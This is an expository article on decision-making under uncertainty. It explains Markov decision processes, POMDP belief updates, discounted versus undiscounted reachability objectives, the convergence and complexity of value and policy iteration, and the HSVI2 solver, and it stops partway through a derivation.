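# Discounted and indefinite-horizon objectives in decision-making under uncertainty, and why verification tools ask undiscounted questions

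## The models and the objectives

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of agents that act step by step in a world whose response to each action depends partly on chance. The agent might be a robot crossing an office building or a network protocol that resends lost packets. Comparing an agent's possible behaviours requires an objective that gives each one a single score. One common objective adds up rewards, counting later ones for less. Another is the probability of reaching a given state, with no time limit. Research on planning and on reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns by trial and error) mostly uses the first, or considers only a set number of steps. Probabilistic model checkers mostly use the second. These programs, such as PRISM and Storm, compute whether a probabilistic model satisfies a formal property, or how likely it is to do so. The choice of objective affects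 which behaviour counts as best and which algorithms can find it.

### Markov decision processes and policies

Both communities start from the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP). Richard Bellman introduced it in 1957 with a problem about a factory machine, which Baier, Hermanns and Katoen retell in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*. The machine makes both good and defective items and sometimes breaks down, and its owner must decide when to inspect it, repair it or wait.

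A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Most versions add a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. At every step the agent sees the current state and picks an action that the state allows. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

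A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a stationary or memoryless policy, always chooses the same action in a given state. Other policies may also depend on the history or the current time, or choose actions at random. Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines the run, so every event, such as visiting a certain state or doing so within ten steps, has a definite probability.

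A five-state example, used many times below, illustrates this. It is adapted from *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026), with the actions renamed. The agent starts in state I, and its objective is to reach the goal.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| I | slow | I with probability 0.9, T with probability 0.1 |
| I | quick | B |
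| T | (only one) | goal with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2 |
| B | return | I |
| B | gamble | goal with probability 0.5, dead end with probability 0.5 |

The goal and the dead end each have a single action that leads back to the same state, so a run that enters either one stays there. T and B stand for the top and bottom routes. The top route is more reliable, but the agent may wait a long time in I before getting onto it. The bottom route takes two steps and fails half the time.

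Only I and B have a choice of actions, two each, so the model has four memoryless policies. Under any policy that chooses slow in I, the run I, I, T, goal has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

### When the agent cannot see the state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models decisions made without full knowledge of the current state, such as those of a robot in a corridor that seldom knows exactly where it is. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Karl Johan Åström in 1965 and the first algorithms for it to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. POMDPs became widely used in AI after *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought them over from operations research.

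A POMDP is an MDP plus a finite set of observations and a probability Z(o | s′, a) of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent sees the observation but not the state. Work on model checking often uses a simpler version, in which each state has one fixed observation that other states may share. This version is equally general, because a noisy sensor can be modelled by including its latest reading in the state.

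The agent's most recent observation is a poor guide to action, since two places that look the same may call for different moves. What the agent needs is its belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has done and observed. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o, its new belief b′ follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

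The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. The denominator is the overall probability of that observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with the goal at cell 3. The three other cells look identical, while the goal is recognisable on sight. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. At first the agent gives cells 1, 2 and 4 a probability of 1/3 each. It moves east and does not see the goal. Before the observation comes in, the probabilities of the four cells after the move are as follows:

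- cell 1: 0.1/3 + 0.1/3 = 0.067, from failed moves that began in cells 1 and 2
- cell 2: 0.9/3 = 0.3, from a successful move that began in cell 1
- cell 3: 0.9/3 + 0.1/3 = 0.333, from cells 2 and 4
- cell 4: 0.9/3 = 0.3, from an agent already against the east wall

The agent does not see the goal, so it cannot be in cell 3. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.667, and dividing each by this sum gives a new belief of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the belief becomes 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure it is at the east end, but it can never be certain while the goal stays out of sight, because any move may have failed.

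Given the belief, further details about earlier actions and observations would not improve the agent's prediction of what comes next. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP. It has the same actions as the POMDP, its transitions come from the update formula, and its reward for action a at belief b is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). This average is exactly the reward the agent can expect, because the agent computes its belief from a correct model. The belief MDP can be much larger than the POMDP, since even four hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs.

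### Four ways to score a run

The agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps, and E denotes the average over all runs under a given policy. The objectives below apply to MDPs and, through the belief MDP, to POMDPs.

**Finite horizon.** The agent maximises the expected reward over the next k steps, with k chosen beforehand:

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁]

The best action now depends on how much time remains. Suppose the only reward in the five-state example is 1 for reaching the goal. With two steps left in I, the agent should play quick and then gamble, which succeeds with probability 0.5, because slow would reach the goal in time with probability only 0.08. With three or more steps left, slow is the better first move. In B, return becomes better than gamble once at least four steps are left. An optimal policy must therefore track the number of steps left, which a memoryless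 policy cannot do.

**Discounted sum.** The agent goes on forever, but each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

If no reward exceeds some number M, the discounted sum cannot exceed M/(1 − γ), so it stays finite however long the run lasts. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the formula as the expected undiscounted sum of rewards in a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. That probability never changes, so the agent always has the same expected time left, and some memoryless policy is optimal.

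**Undiscounted total reward up to an event.** Choose a set of target states and let N be the number of steps a run takes before it first enters one of them, with N = ∞ if it never does. The agent adds up whatever it collects on the way, at full value:

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_N₋₁]

This objective needs more care than the discounted one because the sum may be infinite if N can be infinite. Infinite sums cannot be ranked against each other. Poole and Mackworth point out in the textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes* (2023) that an endless sequence of 1s has the same total as an endless sequence of 100s. If rewards have mixed signs, a sum such as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has no value. Hartmanns and colleagues therefore allow only non-negative rewards and remove states with infinite expected reward before the main computation.

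The most important case here gives a reward of 0 at each step before the run reaches the target set and 1 on arrival. Its value is the probability that the run ever enters the target set, called the reachability probability.

Under the **long-run average** objective, the agent maximises the limit, as n grows, of the expected average reward over the first n steps, so the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect the result. Reachability can also be expressed this way if runs that reach the target stay there forever, collecting 1 at every step there and 0 elsewhere. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses this conversion for two-player games.

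### Infinite and indefinite horizons

Only the finite-horizon objective fixes the length of a run in advance. Problems without a fixed length come in two kinds. An infinite-horizon problem concerns a process that never ends, while an indefinite-horizon problem ends when some event occurs, at a time not known in advance. *1.5 Agent Design Space*, an earlier section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives an example of each. The module that keeps a legged robot upright has to work forever. An agent travelling to some location may not know how many steps the journey will take, but its plan stops when it arrives.

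Setting a large k does not in general turn the second sort of problem into a finite-horizon one. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks note in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) that the conversion needs a bound, known in advance, on the number of steps to the goal. The five-state example has no such bound. An agent that plays slow is still in I after 50 steps with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent, and this probability keeps shrinking with more steps but never reaches zero.

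Planning and model-checking texts use "indefinite horizon" differently, which can confuse readers who move between them. Planning texts tend to assume that an indefinite-horizon run eventually ends. Boutilier and colleagues introduce the term for problems in which the agent can reach the goal with certainty. Model checkers do not assume that the run will end. Hartmanns and colleagues treat the event as the horizon, whether or not it occurs, and the probability that it occurs is often what they want to compute.

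### Reachability as a reward problem

Reachability sounds like a different kind of question from collecting rewards, yet a small change to the model turns it into one. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, add an extra state in which nothing further happens. From a target state the run passes to this extra state, and the passage pays 1. No other transition pays anything. A run that reaches the target therefore collects exactly 1, once, and a run that misses it collects 0. The average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

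expected undiscounted reward = P(N < ∞)

The target gives its reward only once. If it gave a reward of 1 at every step, every successful run would earn an infinite total, and a policy that succeeds one time in a hundred would have the same expected total as one that always succeeds.

Now put a discount factor on the same reward. A run that enters the target after N steps contributes γᴺ instead of 1, and a run that never arrives still contributes 0. Hence

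expected discounted reward = E[γᴺ]

With γ = 0.9, a run that reaches the target after ten steps counts as about 0.35 of a success. Here too, γ can be read as the chance of surviving each step. If a random breakdown ends the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, E[γᴺ] is the probability that the agent reaches the target before a breakdown.

Papers differ over the exponent. Some do not discount the move into the target, which gives γᴺ⁻¹. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) numbers periods instead of steps and gives a reward of 1 − β, where β is the discount factor, in every period the run is in the target. A run that arrives at period t then has a total reward of βᵗ⁻¹. Shifting the exponent by one multiplies every policy's value by the same factor, so the ranking of policies does not change.

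An appendix to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that E[γᴺ] tends to P(N < ∞) as γ approaches 1, both for a fixed policy and when the agent picks the best policy for each γ. The proof splits the runs into those that arrive, for which γᴺ rises to 1, and those that never do, for which it is always 0. The result does not establish how close γ must be to 1 for the two quantities to nearly agree, because that depends on the model.

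Reachability counts only whether the target is reached, so it also differs from another undiscounted objective, the lowest expected cost of reaching the target, which planners call the stochastic shortest path problem. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) illustrates the difference with two small models. In the first, one action reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 3/4, and either may lead to a dead end. The maximum reachability probability is 3/4, but the expected cost of reaching the goal has no sensible value because no policy is sure to get there. In the second, both actions are certain to reach the goal, but one takes a longer path. The shortest-path objective ranks the shorter path higher, while reachability ranks the two equally.

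### The example without discounting

The success probabilities in the five-state example now follow by hand.

The first policy plays quick in I and gamble in B. The run goes straight to B and reaches the goal from there with probability 0.5.

If the agent plays slow in I and gamble in B, it eventually leaves I with probability 1, since the chance of staying for n steps in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to 0. The delay carries no penalty under this objective. From T it reaches the goal directly with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it falls to B, where the gamble succeeds with probability 0.5. The total probability of reaching the goal is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

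If the agent chooses slow in I and return in B, a fall to B only sends it back to the start. Let x be the probability of success from I. Then x = 0.8 + 0.2x, so x = 1. Each trip along the top route fails with probability 0.2, but the agent can retry without limit, and the chance of failing n times in a row is 0.2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. A single run may take very long, but the average is 14 steps.

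| Action in I | Action in B | Probability of reaching the goal | Average steps until the run reaches the goal or the dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick | gamble | 0.5 | 2 |
| slow | gamble | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| slow | return | 1 | 14 |
| quick | return | 0 | never does |

In the first three rows, the more reliable policies take longer, so a low enough discount factor reverses their order. The last policy moves between I and B forever, so it never takes a risk and never reaches the goal. Loops like this, which the agent can choose to stay in, cause most of the difficulty in computing reachability probabilities without a discount factor.

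## How discounting makes the problem computable

Discounting keeps every total finite and lets the user calculate in advance how long a very simple algorithm has to run. Researchers disagree about whether γ also belongs in the agent's objective, and the disagreement starts with what γ means.

### What γ stands for

In financial problems, the discount factor γ can be derived from an interest rate. If money earns interest at rate r per step, a payment of 1 due one step from now is worth 1/(1 + r) today, the formula given in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019). A rate of 5 percent per step gives γ = 0.952, while 5 percent per year with one-day steps gives γ = 0.99987, so interpreting a discount factor requires knowing how long a step lasts.

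The survival reading, which Kaelbling and colleagues mention, goes back to Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which two players repeatedly choose moves at the same time, and their moves determine both a payment and the probabilities of the next state. At every step the game has some chance of ending. The equivalence with discounting is quick to derive. If the chance of ending is 1 − γ after every step, whatever the agent does, the run lasts long enough to pay rₜ with probability γᵗ. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

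E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

and this is the discounted sum. Setting every reward to 1 turns the total into a count of steps, so the average run lasts 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) steps. This number is the **effective horizon**: 20 steps at γ = 0.95, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. It is an average and not a cut-off. At γ = 0.99, a run still has a 37 percent chance of lasting beyond step 100.

The effective horizon is very sensitive to γ when γ is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless income by more than 10 percent. Rounding γ to two decimals can therefore have a larger effect than a designer might expect.

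Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, also trace to Shapley a variant in which the agent receives a single payment, the reward of the state where the run stops. The run stops at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the expected payment is the discounted sum times 1 − γ. Because these probabilities add up to 1, the expected payment is a weighted average of the rewards, on the same scale as the long-run average.

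Economists more often treat γ as impatience: the agent prefers good things sooner, regardless of interest or the risk of breakdown. Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for such preferences in 1960. The model describes people poorly, and Pitis quotes a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue that found it "has little empirical support". A designer can still give an artificial agent such preferences.

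Discounting is also mathematically convenient. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, name the need for finite totals as one reason why researchers discount. On this account, γ measures nothing and is included because the totals could otherwise be infinite.

### Why repeated updates converge

Suppose the agent has a guess V(s) for the value of each state, meaning the best discounted total it can expect from there. The Bellman update, written T, improves the guess by looking one step ahead:

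(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Value iteration applies T repeatedly. This works because T is a contraction, meaning that each application multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ.

To prove this, take two guesses V and W, and let d be the largest gap between them at any state. Pick a state s and suppose that (TV)(s) is the larger of the two new numbers. Let a be the action that attains the maximum for V. The same action is available under W, though it may not be the best one there, so (TW)(s) is at least R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′). Subtracting cancels the reward:

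(TV)(s) − (TW)(s) ≤ γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − W(s′)] ≤ γd

The last step holds because the sum is an average of gaps, none of which exceeds d. If (TW)(s) is the larger number, the same argument works with V and W swapped. The largest gap after the update is therefore at most γd.

Shapley's proof works the same way. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021), a set of lecture notes, reworks it in modern notation. The notes take s to be the smallest chance of stopping at any step and show that each update shrinks the gap by a factor of 1 − s. If M is the largest payment at any step, no player can expect to win more than M/s in total. The chance of stopping may vary with the state and the moves, but the proof uses only the minimum, which must be above zero.

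The equation V = TV has only one solution, because two solutions at distance d would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0 when γ < 1. The dead end in the five-state example shows how uniqueness can fail without discounting. Its only action leads back to itself and gives no reward, so its equation is V = γV, which only V = 0 satisfies. With γ = 1 the equation becomes V = V, which every number satisfies.

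Value iteration also converges to this solution, V\*, from any starting guess. Each update multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so n updates multiply it by at most γⁿ. A poor guess may require more updates.

It remains to check that V\* is the value of the best policy. Start from V = 0 and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. After n updates, the guess at each state is the most that any policy can collect in n steps, since each update adds one step at the front. Everything after that adds at most

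γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + … = γⁿ/(1 − γ)

No policy, even one that remembers its whole history, can beat the n-th guess by more than this bound. Letting n grow shows that no policy beats V\*. A memoryless policy attains V\* by always taking, in each state, an action that gives the maximum at V\*. With this policy fixed, the update loses its "max" but is still a contraction with V\* as its fixed point, so V\* is the policy's value. In a fully observed MDP with a discounted objective, the agent therefore gains nothing from memory. The proof does not depend on the number of states, so it carries over to the belief MDP of a POMDP, where a policy needs to know only the current belief. Each update is much harder there because it has to cover infinitely many beliefs.

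### How many updates are enough

To bring the tail γⁿ/(1 − γ) down to an error ε, n has to be at least ln(ε(1 − γ)) / ln γ, so the number of steps is known before the computation starts. The table uses ε = 0.01. Its last column covers the case in which a run receives a reward of 1 at most once, as in discounted reachability, where the tail is only γⁿ.

| γ | Effective horizon | Updates, rewards of at most 1 per step | Updates, a single reward of 1 |
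|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 149 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 4,603 |

The third column grows a little faster than the effective horizon, from about 7 times the horizon to more than 11 times, because the largest possible total also grows while the allowed error stays at 0.01.

These counts are worst cases, and a program can often stop earlier by tracking how much the values change. Let δ be the largest change at any state in the latest update. By the contraction property, the next change is at most γδ, the one after that at most γ²δ, and so on, so all future changes add up to at most γδ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 99δ. Values that changed by only 0.001 in the last update may therefore still be off by almost 0.1, so a small change is a poor test of accuracy by itself.

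The policy needs a slightly stricter rule, since the agent may overrate one action and underrate another. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995, posted online in 2013) shows that acting on the current values loses at most ε compared with the best policy if δ < ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.00005. At γ = 1 it is zero, so a small change no longer guarantees that the policy is close to the best one.

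### The same guarantee from a finite horizon

If an agent has exactly k steps left, its values can be computed even when the update is not a contraction. The value with zero steps left is 0 everywhere, and applying the update k times with γ = 1 gives the exact values for k steps.

With a fixed number of steps, values depend on how many steps are left, as the best action did in the five-state example. A policy for 1,000 states and 500 steps is therefore a table of 500,000 entries, while a memoryless policy needs only 1,000. The solution is exact for the k-step problem, but without a discount factor there is no general bound on how much later rewards would have added.

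Adding a discount factor to a finite-horizon problem removes much of the computation. If rewards are at most 1, the values with k and k + 1 steps left differ by at most γᵏ, so they hardly change once k is large. *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)* (Tseng, 1990) gives an approximation algorithm for this case whose running time is proportional to log(H), log(1/ε) and 1/(1 − γ), where H is the horizon. Increasing the horizon from a thousand steps to a million only doubles log(H).

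### Running time when γ is fixed

An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. For an MDP, that size consists of the number of states N, the number of actions M and the number of bits B needed to write down the largest probability or reward. A polynomial algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations depends on N and M but not on B.

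MDPs can be solved in polynomial time with or without discounting. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noted that finite-horizon, discounted and long-run average problems all have polynomial solutions. They also proved that all three are among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so parallel algorithms are unlikely to solve any of them very fast. For the infinite-horizon problems, the polynomial guarantee came from linear programming, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Littman and colleagues observed in 1995 that the linear programming algorithms with this guarantee ran extremely slowly in practice. A fixed γ gives a similar guarantee for the simple methods that people actually use.

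Value iteration needs about MN² operations per update. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million operations, so the 917 updates at γ = 0.99 take about 9 billion and the 11,508 at γ = 0.999 take about 115 billion. Littman and colleagues, building on Tseng, show that the number of updates needed to find an exactly optimal policy is polynomial in N, M, B and 1/(1 − γ). The value of any policy is a fraction whose denominator has a limited number of digits, so two different values must differ by at least some minimum amount. Once the error is smaller than that minimum, a nearly optimal policy must be optimal.

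Littman and colleagues use a three-state example to show that the number of updates value iteration needs can grow with 1/(1 − γ). One action has an immediate cost of γ²/(1 − γ) and no cost afterwards. The other has no immediate cost but a cost of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the totals are 98.01 and 99, so the first action is better. Value iteration starting from zero includes only as many of the later costs as it has done updates, so it prefers the second action for about the first 460 updates.

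Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, computes the exact value of the current policy by solving N linear equations, then switches every state at once to the action that is best under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Littman and colleagues showed that it never needs more rounds than value iteration, which makes it polynomial at fixed γ as well. The simplex method for linear programs also moves from policy to policy when applied to an MDP, but it changes the action in one state at a time.

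The choice of which state to change can greatly affect the number of steps. Littman and colleagues describe models, due to Melekopoglou and Condon, on which an algorithm that always changes the lowest-numbered improvable state passes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies, whatever γ is. George Dantzig's rule picks the change with the largest improvement. In 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that both Howard's policy iteration and the simplex method with Dantzig's rule are strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) lists extensions of the policy-iteration result to games in which two players take turns, and to robust MDPs, where the agent knows only a range for the probabilities.

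Value iteration is not strongly polynomial for exactly optimal policies, because it can need arbitrarily many updates to distinguish two nearly tied actions. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) proves that it is strongly polynomial for nearly optimal ones.

The restriction to a fixed γ matters because an algorithm that is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ) can be exponential in the length of its input once γ is part of that input. Writing γ = 0.999999 takes only six decimals, but 1/(1 − γ) is then a million, and each further 9 multiplies it by ten. In *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, Mansour and Singh (2013) call the dependence on 1/(1 − γ) unavoidable for value iteration and look for bounds on policy iteration that do not depend on γ.

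Earlier work had found that policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds when actions have random outcomes. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that Howard's method can need exponentially many rounds even when every action has only one possible outcome and no state offers more than two actions. In their models, the successive policies correspond to binary numbers in increasing order, and γ lies within 1/4ᴺ of 1. This is consistent with Ye's 2011 theorem, since the effective horizon in these models is itself exponential in N. Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial on all deterministic discounted MDPs, whatever γ is, so changing the action in one well-chosen state at a time can be exponentially faster than improving all states at once.

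| Method | γ fixed | γ part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | polynomial, but not strongly | can be exponential |
| Howard's policy iteration | strongly polynomial | can be exponential, even with deterministic moves |
| Simplex with Dantzig's rule | strongly polynomial | strongly polynomial if moves are deterministic |
| Linear programming by general polynomial algorithms | polynomial | polynomial |

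The last row may not hold for robust MDPs. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives algorithms that are strongly polynomial when γ is fixed, but their running-time bounds can be exponential in the number of bits of γ. A linear program that avoided this dependence would yield a polynomial algorithm for parity games, a class of infinite two-player games used in verification.

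### Does γ belong to the goal or to the method?

If γ comes from an interest rate or a breakdown probability, someone can measure it, and it is part of the problem. The dispute is about the many cases where nobody has measured anything and γ is set to 0.99 because the algorithms need a number below 1.

David Blackwell used discounting in 1962 without committing to a particular γ. As Gimbert and Zielonka recount, he was unhappy with the long-run average as a criterion, which ignores any finite number of wasted steps. He proposed instead a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy, and it also maximises the long-run average, though many policies with the best average do not meet Blackwell's criterion.

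Naik and colleagues call acting greedily on discounted values "a solution method, not a problem definition". They are concerned with continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, where the agent never starts afresh. A discounted optimum is usually defined as a policy at least as good as every other policy in every state. If the agent can represent all policies, such a policy exists. An agent that stores its policy in a compact form, such as a small neural network, usually can't represent it. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better in some states and another in others, and the definition doesn't rank them.

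The obvious repair is to average the discounted values over states, which requires weights. Suppose the weights are the fractions of time that the policy spends in each state in the long run. An agent that starts from this distribution stays in it, so it expects the policy's average reward, r̄, at every step. The weighted discounted value is then

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so γ doesn't affect the ranking of policies, and the objective is equivalent to the long-run average. But γ does affect what the usual algorithms do. In an example from the same paper, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 five steps later. The later reward is worth 2γ⁵ now, which exceeds 1 only if γ is above about 0.87. Raising γ doesn't solve this in general, because the required value depends on the model, which a learning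 agent doesn't know, and many learning algorithms become unstable as γ nears 1.

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion also depends on rejecting another set of weights, the probabilities of the starting states. Naik and colleagues reject them because a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again. That is a good reason for a data centre, but a weak one for a robot that sets out from a known place to do one job. For the robot, the discounted value of the starting state gives every policy a single score, so discounting defines an ordinary optimisation problem, which may or may not be the right one to solve.

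Pitis comes from the opposite direction and asks what form rational preferences over endless futures can take. Four of the seven axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory. The others require that the agent ignore actions it will never get to take, that its plans stay consistent from one step to the next, and that the distant future matter less and less. Together they imply that the utility U of taking action a in state s and then following a plan has the form

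U = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · (expected utility of the plan from the next state)

The goal includes a discount factor Γ, which may differ between states and actions. It may exceed 1 in places, provided that the overall effect in the long run is still to discount.

The motivating example is a walker beside a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying forever on the low, middle or high path has utility 100, 0 or 50, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that switch between paths. Fitting rewards to the high path and the four mixed routes with γ = 0.9 gives the low and middle paths utilities of −30 and −20 instead of 100 and 0, which reverses their order. No other constant γ below 1 removes the reversal. One could reject the assigned utilities as odd, but they violate none of the seven axioms.

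Another theorem in the same paper gives some support to the method side. For any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have a best policy, and for any γ below 1, some set of rewards gives an ordinary discounted MDP the same best policy and the same optimal values. A designer who cares only about the optimum may therefore choose γ freely and adjust the rewards to match. However, the formula for those rewards contains the optimal utilities, so the designer must already have solved the problem. The modified MDP may also rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, which matters for an agent that never quite reaches the optimum, because it has to choose among those policies.

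Recent work has continued both lines. *AdaGamma* (2026) lets the discount factor in reinforcement learning depend on the state. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) takes the method view and calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack dating back to Bellman". In its example, an agent starts at one end of a row of six positions and the goal is at the other. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the start costs 1 per step. Without discounting, walking to the goal costs 15 and staying forever has infinite cost. At γ = 0.9, walking costs about 11.4 and staying forever costs 10, so the optimal discounted policy never leaves the start.

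## Why planning and reinforcement learning tools use discounting and finite horizons

Few people who use a planner choose for themselves whether to discount, because the choice is largely built into their tools. The best-known POMDP solvers need γ below 1 to terminate. Planning competitions moved to problems with a fixed number of steps, and reinforcement learning libraries usually set γ to 0.99 by default. Fijalkow and colleagues note that most applications of POMDPs, including robot navigation, treatment planning and dialogue systems, use a discounted or finite-horizon sum. Ho and colleagues attribute this practice to tractability, and the design of the solvers supports that explanation.

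### Storing values as vectors

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a program cannot store a separate value for each, but it can store plans. A plan fixes in advance what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations. Its **α-vector** lists, for each hidden state s, the expected total reward α(s) of following the plan from s. At belief b, the plan's value is the average of these numbers weighted by b, Σₛ b(s) α(s), and the best of several plans is the one with the largest average.

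The four-cell corridor from the first section gives a small example with two one-step plans, moving east and moving west, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.1 from cell 4, so its vector over cells 1, 2 and 4 is (0, 0.9, 0.1). The vector for moving west is (0, 0.1, 0.9). After one failed move east, the belief over these cells is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), and both plans are worth 0.45. After a second failure, the belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0.736), and moving east is worth 0.22 while moving west is worth 0.68. The two vectors are enough to compare the plans at any belief.

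Exact value iteration has to build every plan that might be best for some belief, and it represents each plan as a vector. With |A| actions and |O| observations, n vectors can turn into |A| · n^|O| after one update. With two actions and two observations, 1 vector can grow to 2, 8, 128 and then 32,768 in four updates. Programs can discard vectors that are never the best, but according to *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2005, posted online in 2012), this has not been enough for larger problems.

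Point-based solvers update only at selected beliefs. At belief b, the solver finds the stored plan that does best after each action and observation, combines these plans into one new plan per action, and keeps the new plan that is best at b. That plan's vector is valid at every belief, so an update at b often improves the estimate at nearby beliefs.

### How HSVI2 searches

The solvers differ in how they select beliefs. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004, posted online in 2012) introduced heuristic search value iteration (HSVI). HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best discounted total at every belief and tries to close the gap between them at the initial belief, b₀. A faster version, HSVI2, followed in 2005.

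The lower bound is a set of α-vectors, each backed by something the agent could really do. To start it off, suppose the agent repeats one action forever and always collects the smallest reward that this action can give. The best such total is

maxₐ minₛ R(s, a) / (1 − γ)

HSVI2 then tightens this lower bound by computing what each policy of repeating one action forever earns from each state. For the upper bound, it assumes the agent has more information than it does. HSVI solved the MDP in which the agent sees the state, and HSVI2 uses a tighter bound in which, in effect, the agent learns each state one step late. The program stores upper-bound values at a set of beliefs and interpolates between them. The result is still an upper bound because a mixture of two beliefs can't be worth more than the same mixture of their values, since an agent that knew which of the two applied would do at least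 as well.

A trial then runs as follows, for a target error ε at the start:

1. Begin at b₀ with depth t = 0.
2. For each action, compute an upper bound on what it can lead to, and take the action with the highest one.
3. Pick an observation, and move to the belief that follows from the action and the observation. The depth rises by 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gap between the bounds at the current belief is at most εγ^(−t).
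5. Go back up the path to b₀, updating both bounds at every belief on the way.

Trials continue until the gap at b₀ is at most ε. The program then returns the policy associated with the lower bound, and this policy's value is at most ε below that of the best policy.

Choosing the action with the highest upper bound is self-correcting, because if that action is bad, further search lowers its upper bound until another action's is higher. A search that followed the highest lower bound could stay with a bad action forever, since further search can only raise that bound.

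HSVI2 picks the observation with the largest product of probability and **excess uncertainty**, which is the gap at the resulting belief minus the gap permitted at that depth. Suppose ε = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and the next belief lies at depth 10, where the permitted gap is 0.1/0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.167. One observation has probability 0.8 and leads to a gap of 0.25, and another has probability 0.2 and leads to a gap of 0.9. Their weighted excesses are about 0.07 and 0.15, so the search follows the less likely observation, because the gap after the more likely one is already close to the permitted gap.

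### Why the search stops

The tolerance εγ^(−t) grows with depth, and this is what guarantees that HSVI2 finishes. Both bounds at a belief include the same immediate reward, so that reward cancels when one subtracts them. What remains is

gap at the parent ≤ γ · (average gap at the children)

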